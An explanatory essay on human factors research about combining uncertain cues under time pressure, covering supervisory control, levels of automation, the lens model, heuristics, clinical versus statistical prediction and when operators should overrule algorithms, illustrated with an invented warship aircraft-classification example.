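# Combining cues under time pressure: when to help operators reason and when to let automation take over

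## What does it mean for a machine to combine cues for an operator?

Airline pilots, power-plant operators, intensive-care staff and air-defence crews increasingly supervise machines rather than work them by hand. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this *supervisory control*. The person monitors a largely automated process and intervenes at intervals. To intervene, the person often has to judge what is happening from several signs, none of them conclusive, and may have only minutes or seconds to do so. A computer can help with that judgement, make it for the person, or act on it without waiting for the person. Researchers have studied the choice between these options for about half a century, mostly in aviation, process control, medicine and the military.

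### Supervising a process

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the term "supervisory control" by analogy with a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. It gives a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, the operator sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while a computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors, acting on the process and reading the sensors again. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set altitude works this way. The broad sense also includes a computer that only turns raw data into a combined display, or turns a command into detailed control actions without checking their effect. The two can look alike to the operator, because everything arrives through the computer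 in both cases. This subject needs the broad sense, because a machine that only combines cues does not close the control loop.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience. The hard judgements come between monitoring and intervening, when the operator must decide whether the readings justify intervention. Automation does not remove that decision. In the nuclear plants they considered, electronic safeguards responded to extreme abnormalities, but operators had to take the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures entirely themselves.

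### Cues, and what the operator makes of them

A *cue* is a piece of information, such as a reading, a symptom or a radar track, that gives uncertain evidence about a situation. *Cue integration* means combining several cues into one judgement of what is happening. For example, falling blood pressure and a rising heart rate in an intensive care patient are consistent with either internal bleeding or a severe infection. A high fever would make infection more likely, while recent surgery might make bleeding more likely again. A doctor who settles on one diagnosis has integrated the cues, whether by weighing them carefully or by recognising a familiar pattern.

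A cue that is usually reliable can sometimes mislead operators badly. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it as steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. An older version of the NRC's account, the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, adds that no instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor core. The operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. Because that level was high, they assumed water covered the core and took a series of actions that made the accident worse.

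Those operators lacked *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, treats these as three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them and projecting their future state. The distinction is useful because the levels can fail separately. At Three Mile Island, the staff had plenty to perceive as alarms rang and warning lights flashed. But they did not comprehend that the plant was losing coolant, so they had no sound basis for projecting what the core would do.

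The *time budget* is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still helps. For a pilot descending through cloud towards high ground, it might start with an altitude reading that does not fit the chart. It ends when even a full-power climb would no longer clear the ridge. The budget starts when the sign appears, whether or not the pilot notices it, so any delay in noticing leaves less time to think. Better sensors can lengthen the budget by producing a usable sign earlier.

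*Over-reliance* means following or trusting automation when checking it, or deciding without it, would have given a better result. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which some pilots followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft even though the physical feel of the flight contradicted it. The cause may be too little monitoring (automation complacency) or using the machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself (automation bias). Because checking takes time, whether it would give a better result depends partly on how much time the operator has. Accepting a diagnosis unchecked might be over-reliance with ten minutes to spare but the best available choice with only ten seconds.

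### What a machine can take over

People often speak of automation as if a system either had it or did not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced that picture with one in which designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Their model distinguishes four kinds of work, the *stages of automation*. Patient care supplies an example of each:

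1. **Gathering information.** A monitor alerts staff to abnormal symptoms.
2. **Analysing information.** A program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. **Selecting an action.** A program recommends a treatment on the basis of the diagnosis.
4. **Carrying out the action.** An automated infusion pump delivers the drug.

Cue integration belongs to the analysis stage, so a machine combines cues for an operator when it does the work of that stage, whatever else it does before or after. The stages can be automated fairly independently. A hospital could let a program make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the physician, or do the reverse.

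Within each stage the machine can do more or less, and these gradations are the *levels*. At the analysis stage, a master alarm that merely signals a fault somewhere in the plant sits at a lower level than an alarm that names the fault. For choosing and carrying out actions there is a well-known ladder of ten levels by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reproduce it in a primer on air defence for the US Army:

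| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator does all the work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the operator only on request |
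| 9 | Carries it out and informs the operator only if its program calls for that |
| 10 | Acts autonomously and takes no account of the operator |

The important step for an operator short of time is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

### Degree of automation

Stages and levels together give the *degree of automation*, which is how much of the work the machine does. It rises with later stages and with higher levels within a stage. (Usage varies here. The National Academies treat "level of automation" and "degree of automation" as synonyms, whereas here a level always lies within one stage.)

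Manzey and colleagues compared degrees of automation in an experiment with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify its cause and send the right repair order. One group worked unaided, clicking on tanks, flow meters and history graphs to see readings that stayed visible for ten seconds each. Most faults could be diagnosed from two to four readings. A second group received an automatic diagnosis and planned the repair themselves. A third received the diagnosis and a list of actions to perform. For the fourth, the aid carried out the whole plan once the participant confirmed it. Each aid did everything the previous one did and more, so their order is clear.

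But degree of automation only puts systems in order. A rank of 2 does not mean that an aid does twice the work of an aid of rank 1, and the step from a diagnosis to a recommendation need not equal the step from a recommendation to its execution. Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked at all. Suppose one hospital system states a firm diagnosis but recommends nothing, while another only groups related symptoms on the screen and then lists some possible treatments. The first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, while the second reaches a later stage. To rank them, a designer would need a common unit for stages and levels, and none is accepted.

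Critics cited by the National Academies find such schemes unscientific, tied to a fixed division of labour, and mistaken in treating people and machines as interchangeable. In replies cited in the same report, Endsley and David Kaber, another human factors researcher, argue that the schemes give a definite meaning to "semi-autonomous", that a system can change level from moment to moment, and that anyone who builds an automated system has to settle the questions they address somehow. Yet Kaber concedes that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree in their response to him. It seems right, then, to limit the stages and levels to describing what a machine does, which they do well. Only observation and experiment can show how operators respond to it.

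### An approaching aircraft

An invented case is the example throughout. An officer on a warship sees an unidentified aircraft approaching on radar and must classify it as hostile or not hostile. The time budget runs from the first usable radar track to the last moment the ship could defend itself. Both errors are grave, because the officer may leave the ship open to attack or fire on an airliner.

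Five cues are available. Each has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the cue occurs with hostile aircraft as with non-hostile aircraft. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Cue | Likelihood ratio | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No reply to radio calls | 3 | Three times as common among hostile aircraft |
| Outside the civil air corridor | 2 | Twice as common among hostile aircraft |
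| Descending towards the ship | 4 | Four times as common among hostile aircraft |
| Transponder sends a civil code | 1/10 | Ten times as common among aircraft that are not hostile |
| Speed typical of an airliner | 1/2 | Twice as common among aircraft that are not hostile |

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the aircraft is hostile, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is not, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the cue provides no evidence either way. The ratio of 3 for radio silence would arise if, say, 90 of every 100 hostile aircraft and 30 of every 100 other aircraft ignored the ship's calls. Even with this ratio, most silent aircraft will be harmless if hostile aircraft are rare.

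For that reason the officer also needs a starting point, the *prior odds*, which describe how common hostile aircraft are before any of the five cues comes in. Here they are 1 to 20, or one hostile aircraft for every twenty that are not. Three cues point towards hostile and two point away, but they differ in strength, so a simple count could mislead. The ratios are also less certain than they look in a table. They depend on what other traffic flies in the area, and an enemy who knew how much weight the officer gives to a civil transponder code could send one.

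### Three ways to divide the work

A designer could equip this ship in three broadly different ways.

The machine can help while the officer still combines the cues. It might collect the five cues and show them side by side, perhaps marking which way each one points and how strongly, and leave the officer to form the judgement. Or it might wait for the officer's judgement and comment only if the officer seems to have overlooked something.

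Alternatively, the machine combines the cues and the officer decides. The screen shows a result, such as "probably not hostile" or a probability, and the officer accepts or rejects it. This kind of automation is a *decision aid*. It may only give an assessment, or it may also recommend an action, such as another radio warning. An aid that carries out its own plan is still a decision aid if the operator must confirm the plan first, as with the most automated aid in the life-support experiment.

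The machine can also act on its own, classifying the aircraft and responding without waiting for approval, though the officer may be able to stop it. This corresponds to level 6 and above on Sheridan's ladder. Some US Air Force fighters already carry a ground-collision avoidance system that takes over the controls when a crash into terrain is imminent, and the National Academies note that it has been credited with saving several lives. In both Gulf wars, US forces used the Patriot air-defence system against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring it. Hawley and colleagues judge those engagements a success, but they also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they trace to misclassified radar tracks.

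## How do operators judge a situation when time is short?

An officer can misjudge an approaching aircraft for several reasons. The cues may not reliably identify the aircraft. The officer may be wrong about which cues matter, or may be right but apply that knowledge inconsistently from one aircraft to the next. It helps to know which problem is present, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

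### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured cues as a lens between the true state of the world and a person's judgement of it. Later psychologists turned this picture, the *lens model*, into an equation. To apply it, a researcher collects many judgements by one operator, together with the true answers, and fits two linear models to the same cues. One model predicts the true answer and the other predicts the operator's judgement. (Fitting a model to someone's past decisions in this way is *policy capturing*.) The equation is:

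A = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

- A, achievement, is the correlation between the operator's judgements and the true answers.
- G, knowledge, is the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high if the operator weighs the cues much as the environment does.
- E, predictability, is how closely the best linear combination of the cues matches the true answers.
- S, consistency, is how closely a linear combination of the cues matches the operator's own judgements.
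- C is the correlation between the errors of the two models. It is above zero if the operator picks up something real that the linear models miss.

When C is zero, achievement is G × E × S. If an operator has a knowledge (G) of 0.95 and a consistency (S) of 0.7, and the environment has a predictability (E) of 0.9, achievement is 0.60. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.63, whereas raising consistency to 0.9 would bring it to 0.77. Even with perfect knowledge and consistency, achievement would be 0.9, because the cues predict no better than that.

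Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling and analysis of a dynamic judgment task*, used the lens model to find out why some people did better than others in a command-and-control task. The task simulated a warship's combat information center, where the crew track and identify contacts. It was part of a research programme on decisions under stress that the US Navy began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Because the situation kept changing, the researchers built a separate, time-dependent model of the environment for each participant.

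The participants weighed the cues in similar ways. Good performers differed from poor ones more in how well they carried out their strategy than in what they knew about the task. In a later chapter on this research, *Knowledge versus Execution in Dynamic Judgment Tasks* (2012), Bisantz and colleagues are more cautious and attribute the differences partly to consistency and partly to knowledge. Either way, reminding operators which cues matter would solve only part of the problem. They would also need practice applying what they know, or a machine that combines the cues the same way every time.

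### Four ways to reach a judgement

The lens model describes how good a judgement is, but a linear model can fit someone's judgements without describing how that person made them. Psychologists have proposed several procedures that people may use, and these do not all give the same answer for the aircraft example.

*Weighted adding* uses everything. The officer gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. An officer who used the likelihood ratios as rough weights would get 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 for hostile and 10 + 2 = 12 for not hostile. The result is sensitive to the weights, though. If the officer trusted the transponder only half as much, hostile would win by 9 to 7. (The full probability calculation, which also allows for how rare hostile aircraft are, puts the chance that this one is hostile at about 6%.)

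*Tallying* counts cues without weighting them. In *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) define it as a rule that places an object in a category if the number of cues pointing to that category reaches a set cut-off. Three of the officer's five cues point to hostile, so with a cut-off of three the officer classifies the aircraft as hostile. Tallying is a *heuristic*, a simple rule of judgement that ignores part of the available information. Here it ignores that the transponder code is much stronger evidence than any other cue.

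*Take-the-best* ignores even more. It was originally meant for comparing two objects, for example to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and chooses the city it favours. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when it distinguishes the objects, so a cue that is right in eight such cases out of ten has a validity of 0.8. Bryant (2009), in *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification*, describes a version for classifying a single object, in which the person finds the most valid cue and chooses the class it favours. In the example, the officer reads the civil transponder code, concludes that the aircraft is not hostile and checks no other cues.

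But a person in a hurry may not start with the most valid cue. A descent towards the ship is probably the most striking thing on the screen, and an officer who reacts to that alone will conclude that the aircraft is hostile. The officer is using almost the same procedure as take-the-best, but starting with the wrong cue.

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the model of *recognition-primed decision* from studies of fire commanders and other experienced people. In this model, the operator recognises the situation as a familiar type, without counting or ranking cues. Recognising the type brings to mind a likely explanation, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response. The operator imagines carrying out that response and, if it seems likely to work, does so without comparing it with others. If events contradict the expectation, the operator reassesses the situation.

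An officer who has watched many airliners descend towards a nearby airport might recognise another and expect it to turn at a certain point. Another officer, who has seen silent, descending aircraft mostly as attackers in exercises, might recognise an attack from the same five cues. The judgement therefore depends on the officer's past experience and on whether that experience resembles the present situation.

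### What a deadline changes

Much of the evidence on deadlines comes from choices between gambles. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) first simulated ten decision rules on a computer. They broke each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and imposed time pressure by limiting the number of steps. On their scale, random choice scored 0 and weighted adding with no limit on steps scored 1.

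With at most 50 steps, the accuracy of weighted adding fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while that of *elimination by aspects* fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Elimination by aspects discards every option below a cut-off on the most important attribute, then repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. Under the tightest limit, it was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. It checks all the options early on, whereas weighted adding evaluates them one at a time and may not have reached the best one when time runs out.

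That advantage does not carry over directly to a single aircraft, because there are no other options to compare it with. But an unfinished calculation can still mislead. Suppose the officer weighs radio silence first, then the position outside the corridor, then the descent, and then has to decide. All three cues suggest that the aircraft is hostile, and the officer has not yet weighed the two that suggest otherwise. An officer using take-the-best would have finished after one cue.

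Payne and colleagues then ran experiments with people. In one, 16 students chose among sets of four gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99, sometimes with no time limit and sometimes within 15 seconds. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and each box opened only while the student pointed at it, so the researchers could record what each student looked at and for how long. Under the deadline, the students opened about 17 boxes per problem instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. The share of time they spent on the most likely outcome rose a little, from 37% to 40%. They also shifted slightly from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing the gambles on one outcome at a time, though this shift was not quite statistically significant.

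In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They too worked faster, but they focused only marginally more on the most likely outcome and showed no sign of changing their rule. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter out less important information, and change their rule only if that is not enough. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups with different deadlines, and nobody went through the whole sequence as a deadline tightened.

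The 15-second limit also reduced accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, on a scale like the simulation's, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session. After some practice, the students did about as well with the deadline as without it. This is encouraging for tasks that operators perform under pressure every day, but less so for rare emergencies, which they face without that practice.

Time pressure does not always make judgement worse. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), it led people to predict the more likely outcome more often, which improved their results. Aiming for accuracy can also backfire when delay is costly. In the experiments in *When time is money*, people generally adapted well to this pressure, but they earned less when they aimed to be accurate than when they aimed to save effort.

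### How people classify threats

Operators usually have to identify something before they can decide what to do about it. Rothrock and Kirlik (2003), in *Inferring Rule-Based Strategies in Dynamic Judgment Tasks*, argue that people in fast, information-rich tasks often follow rules that do not weigh cues against each other. An officer might treat any aircraft with a civil code as harmless, regardless of other cues. A linear model describes such a rule badly because, in such a model, enough evidence on one side can always outweigh evidence on the other.

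Rothrock and Kirlik therefore searched for sets of if-then rules instead of weights. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. A good rule set had to cover all of a person's judgements, be as specific as possible and contain no unnecessary rules. They tried the method on the highest and lowest scorers in a simulated combat information center. For the highest scorer, a lens model analysis had given a C of 1, which means that this person's judgements fully reflected the pattern in the environment that the linear models had missed. The inferred rules helped explain what this person knew.

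Raising C from 0 to 1 would lift achievement from 0.60 to 0.91 for the operator in the numerical example above. This complicates the finding about execution, because someone who appears inconsistent when analysed with a linear model may be following a good rule faithfully. The study analysed only two people, so it illustrates this possibility but does not establish how common it is. A later chapter on the method, *Inferring Fast and Frugal Heuristics from Human Judgment Data* (2012), describes it as not yet fully mature.

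David Bryant, of Canada's defence research agency, tested larger groups in three experiments, published in 2007 and summarised in the 2009 report. Participants learned to classify simulated aircraft on a radar screen as friend or foe from four uncertain cues. Of those who followed an identifiable strategy, about half appeared to use a simple heuristic, and the rest combined more of the cues. Milder time pressure hardly changed this, but with a limit of four seconds, most people used take-the-best or guessed. People with ample time generally used weighted adding or judged as if they had calculated the probabilities. Participants had to inspect the cues one by one, and four seconds was barely enough to inspect them all.

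The 2009 report adds two experiments with 48 people each. Participants practised on 300 contacts with feedback and then classified 100 more without it. The most valid cue took a given value in 90% of friends and 10% of foes, while for the weakest cue the figures were 60% and 40%. To tell which strategy people used, Bryant included contacts for which the strategies gave different answers. On some of these, the best cue favoured friend by 9 to 1, but the other three together favoured foe by about 14 to 1. A person relying on the best cue would answer "friend", and a person combining all four would answer "foe".

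One experiment compared drawings of aircraft with written descriptions. The format made no significant difference to which strategies people used, but only 19 of the 48 people used the same strategy both times, so strategy choice does not seem to be a fixed trait. The choice also mattered little for accuracy. Perfect use of take-the-best would have given 90.0% correct answers and the full probability calculation 90.2%, while participants had reached only about 80% by the end of their practice. They lost far more accuracy through imperfect learning or uneven application than they could have lost by picking the simpler method, which fits what Bisantz and colleagues found.

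In the other experiment, participants classified pictures of soldiers, which they saw for either half a second or up to 16 seconds. After the short exposure, 21 participants used take-the-best, compared with 19 after the long one. But the experiment limited viewing time more than thinking time, because people could still take their time to answer after the picture had gone, so the result does not show that deadlines are harmless.

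Which cue was the most valid had a very large effect. When it was the soldier's uniform, 35 of the 48 people used take-the-best and 4 judged as if they had calculated the probabilities. When it was the helmet, 5 of the same people used take-the-best and 30 judged as if they had calculated the probabilities. Bryant suggests that a uniform catches the eye, so people soon notice that it is a good guide and look no further. With the helmet, he thinks, no good cue stood out, so they looked at everything. He came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and had only informal reports that the uniform was more striking.

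In *Combat Identification Decision Making*, Bryant (2010) found that people were no more likely to use a simple heuristic when they had a second task to do at the same time. The second task slowed those who used the simple heuristic more than those who combined cues. Bryant suggests that following an explicit rule takes deliberate attention, while combining cues can become automatic. If so, a rule with fewer steps is not always easier to follow under load.

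Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making*, built a three-cue heuristic that predicted around 80% of British Army experts' infantry decisions. This suggests that three cues carry most of the information in such decisions, but not that the experts used the heuristic, since a weighted sum might have predicted the same decisions.

People make many mistakes even when they know the rule. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) measured performance without a decision aid in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*. Their 35 participants, mostly students, classified contacts at sea as friendly, uncertain or suspect, with 30 contacts in each 12-minute scenario. They had learned a tallying rule based on seven features, in which up to two suspicious features meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain,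 and five or more meant suspect. The features changed twice during each scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

Participants classified about 81% of contacts correctly, and their errors tended towards the less threatening class. Depending on the scenario, they identified 96% to 98% of the friendly contacts but only 60% to 75% of the suspect ones. When they labelled a contact suspect, they were right about nine times in ten or more. Schulze and colleagues interpret this as caution about overstating threats and link it to recognition-primed decision, with people keeping to a harmless interpretation until strong evidence contradicts it. A simpler explanation may be that participants overlooked some suspicious features and so counted too few, which would also make contacts seem less threatening. Because participants had been given the rule, the study shows how well people carry out a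 strategy, not which one they would have chosen.

### When a shortcut is good enough

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust heuristics. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work began around 1970, studied them largely through the errors they produce. One such error is *anchoring*, or starting from an initial value and adjusting too little. In an experiment from their 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Although the wheel was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Researchers in this tradition also stress that people give too much weight to whatever stands out and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

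On the warship these errors could reinforce each other. The officer notices the striking descent and forms a first impression of an attack. The officer then looks for evidence that would fit an attack and finds that the aircraft is outside the civil corridor. When the officer finally notices the civil transponder code, it shifts the judgement less than it should. Some evidence from aviation suggests that resisting a first impression helps. According to PsyPost's *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies*, pilots who scored higher on a test of overriding intuitive answers also made better decisions in simulated emergencies. This is a correlation, and those pilots may also have differed in other ways.

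Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate. Their argument starts from the sources of error in prediction:

Total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the systematic gap between a model's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions depend on which past cases it learned from. A model with many weights can have little bias, but if it learns from few cases, it will fit their accidental features and predict new cases badly. A heuristic has more bias but less variance, so its total error can be smaller. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison on 20 real-world data sets in which take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression did. Its advantage was larger where there were few cases per cue, though regression becomes more accurate given enough data.

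Take-the-best also does as well as a linear model in some situations. This happens when each cue's weight exceeds the sum of the weights of all less important cues, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, because the weaker cues together can never outweigh a stronger one. It also happens when no cue contradicts the rest, because the number of cues the person consults then hardly matters.

The aircraft example meets neither condition. The likelihood ratios of independent cues multiply, so the descent and the radio silence alone favour "hostile" by 4 × 3 = 12, which outweighs the transponder's 10. All five cues together lean slightly towards "hostile", and only the rarity of hostile aircraft makes "not hostile" the better answer. Take-the-best uses neither that rarity nor the other four cues, so its success here is partly luck.

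The two views can be reconciled because they suit different conditions. Gigerenzer's group is right when the operator knows which cue is best, and either that cue outweighs the others or there are too few past cases to estimate good weights. The case for their view is stronger when there is no time for anything else. Tversky and Kahneman's tradition is the better guide when the striking cue is not the informative one, when several weaker cues together outweigh the strongest, or when a first impression forms before the best evidence arrives. Much of this is extrapolation from simpler tasks. Rehak, Taylor and colleagues (2010) reviewed the research for the Canadian military in *Cue Integration in Dynamic Decision Making* and found little on how people combine cues while the situation is changing.

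Feedback probably decides many of these cases. In Bryant's experiment with the soldiers, most people turned to the other cues when the uniform was a poor guide, which supports Gigerenzer's view that people can fit their strategy to the environment. But they had first practised on 300 soldiers and learned each time whether they were right. Hostile aircraft are so rare that an officer at sea has little chance to learn from experience whether a civil code or a steep descent is the better guide. The order in which the officer checks the cues then has to come from training or from whatever stands out on the screen.

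## When does an algorithm combine cues better than a person?

*Algorithm* here means any fixed procedure that turns cues into a judgement, from a sum on paper to a large AI model. An algorithm uses every cue its designers gave it, in the same way each time, whether or not the cue stands out on the screen. Psychologists have compared such procedures with expert judgement since the 1950s.

### Experts against formulas

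In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts of a case and forms an opinion, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. He reviewed the studies then available, on outcomes such as college grades and parole violations, and found that the formulas nearly always predicted at least as well as the experts.

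Later research mostly supported him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in just under half of them, the two were about equally accurate in a similar number, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They kept their advantage over more experienced judges, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview with the person.

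A formula can combine cues better than a person even without good weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared judges with several linear models, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. The weights came from a regression fitted to past cases, were equal for all cues, or were drawn at random with only the direction of each cue fixed. Another model was built to imitate the judges. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, so 1 would be perfect prediction.

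| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

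Even random weights beat the average judge every time. Regression beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnosis, where 861 patients were available to estimate 11 weights. For the grades, 90 students were available to estimate 10 weights. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 past cases per cue before it does better than equal weights.

Equal weighting resembles tallying, which gave the wrong answer about the approaching aircraft. But Dawes's cues differed less in strength than the officer's did. His judges also mostly had to rank people, and a ranking doesn't depend on how rare an outcome is.

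Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on their feature ratings did, so the doctors had picked up useful information and lost it when they combined the features.

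None of these judges had to answer within seconds, and most were predicting something months or years away, so the results do not show how large the advantage would be on a warship. But inconsistency also seemed to hold back the poorer performers in the naval simulation, and a formula is consistent however little time there is.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

The model of the judge in the table comes from policy capturing and replaces the person whose judgements it was fitted to. Although it is fitted without data on the true outcomes, it usually predicts them better than the judge does. In one study that Dawes cites, this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists.

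The model does better because it is consistent. A person may weigh the same cues differently when tired, distracted or influenced by the previous case. The model applies the person's average weights every time, so its consistency (S) in the lens model equation is 1. A model of the operator in the earlier example would achieve about 0.86, compared with the operator's 0.60.

The model also discards anything the operator picks up that a linear model cannot express, represented by C in the equation. The operator in that example would outperform the model only if C were above about 0.82. The highest scorer in the naval simulation had a C of 1, so replacing that person with a linear model would have been a mistake.

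In Dawes's comparison, random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, so the models' gain is not evidence that the judges' weights contain much expertise. The gain seems to come from applying any reasonable weights consistently, provided each cue points in the right direction.

The way cues are coded can matter more than their weights. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and models built to imitate them about 72%, an apparent exception to the rule that such models beat the people they imitate. Another researcher then rescaled some financial ratios that had very uneven distributions, and 72% of the models became more accurate than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

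### The aircraft calculation

For the approaching aircraft, the algorithm is a multiplication:

Posterior odds = prior odds × the likelihood ratios of all the cues

The *posterior odds* are the odds that the aircraft is hostile after all the cues are taken into account. The product of the five ratios is 3 × 2 × 4 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1.2. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 20 gives posterior odds of 1.2/20 = 0.06. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.06/1.06, or about 6%.

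That answer depends on every input being right. Suppose the civil transponder code came from another aircraft nearby. It then provides no evidence about this one, so its ratio should be 1 instead of 1/10. The posterior odds rise to 0.6 and the probability to 37.5%. Or suppose the system reports a descent when the aircraft is climbing, and climbing has a ratio of 1/4. Replacing the 4 with 1/4 lowers the probability to about 0.4%. One wrong cue can make an aircraft look six times less dangerous than it is, or fifteen times more dangerous. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the wrong input.

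Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the cues are independent within each class. Among hostile aircraft, one cue must not make another more or less likely, and the same must be true among other aircraft. Suppose that 5% of hostile aircraft and 50% of others send a civil code, while 30% of hostile aircraft and 60% of others fly at an airliner's speed. These figures give the example's ratios of 1/10 and 1/2. If the cues are independent, their combined ratio is 1/20.

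But an attacker posing as an airliner would probably copy both the code and the speed. If every hostile aircraft that sends a civil code also flies at an airliner's speed, the two cues occur together in 5% of hostile aircraft, rather than the 1.5% expected if the cues were independent. They still occur together in 30% of non-hostile aircraft. The combined ratio is then 1/6, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 17%, nearly three times the original answer, because the simple calculation counted much of the same evidence twice.

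A designer can avoid this by estimating one ratio for the combination. That takes more past cases, though, and past attacks are scarce.

### When to overrule the algorithm

An algorithm can be trusted when the relation between cues and outcomes is the same as when the designers measured it. On the warship, that relation would change if attackers learned to send civil codes, because the ratio of 1/10 would then drift towards 1. The sensors must also work and measure what the designers think they measure. Finally, the case at hand must resemble the cases used to build the algorithm. Ratios from a quiet stretch of ocean may be wrong near a busy airport, where descending aircraft are usually about to land. Dawes adds that linear models work well when each cue points the same way whatever the other cues are, a condition that descent near an airport also breaks.

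Even when all this holds, a person may have information that the algorithm lacks. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. For the officer, a *broken-leg cue* might be a call from an airport to say that an airliner has lost its radio and is diverting past the ship. The system has no input for such a call, which would explain the airliner's silence, its position outside the corridor and perhaps its descent.

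But people also see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when overriding an AI improves accuracy. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer on which both agree, each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's total and each mistaken override removes one. The pair is therefore more accurate than either member alone only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

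They checked this against seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
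| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
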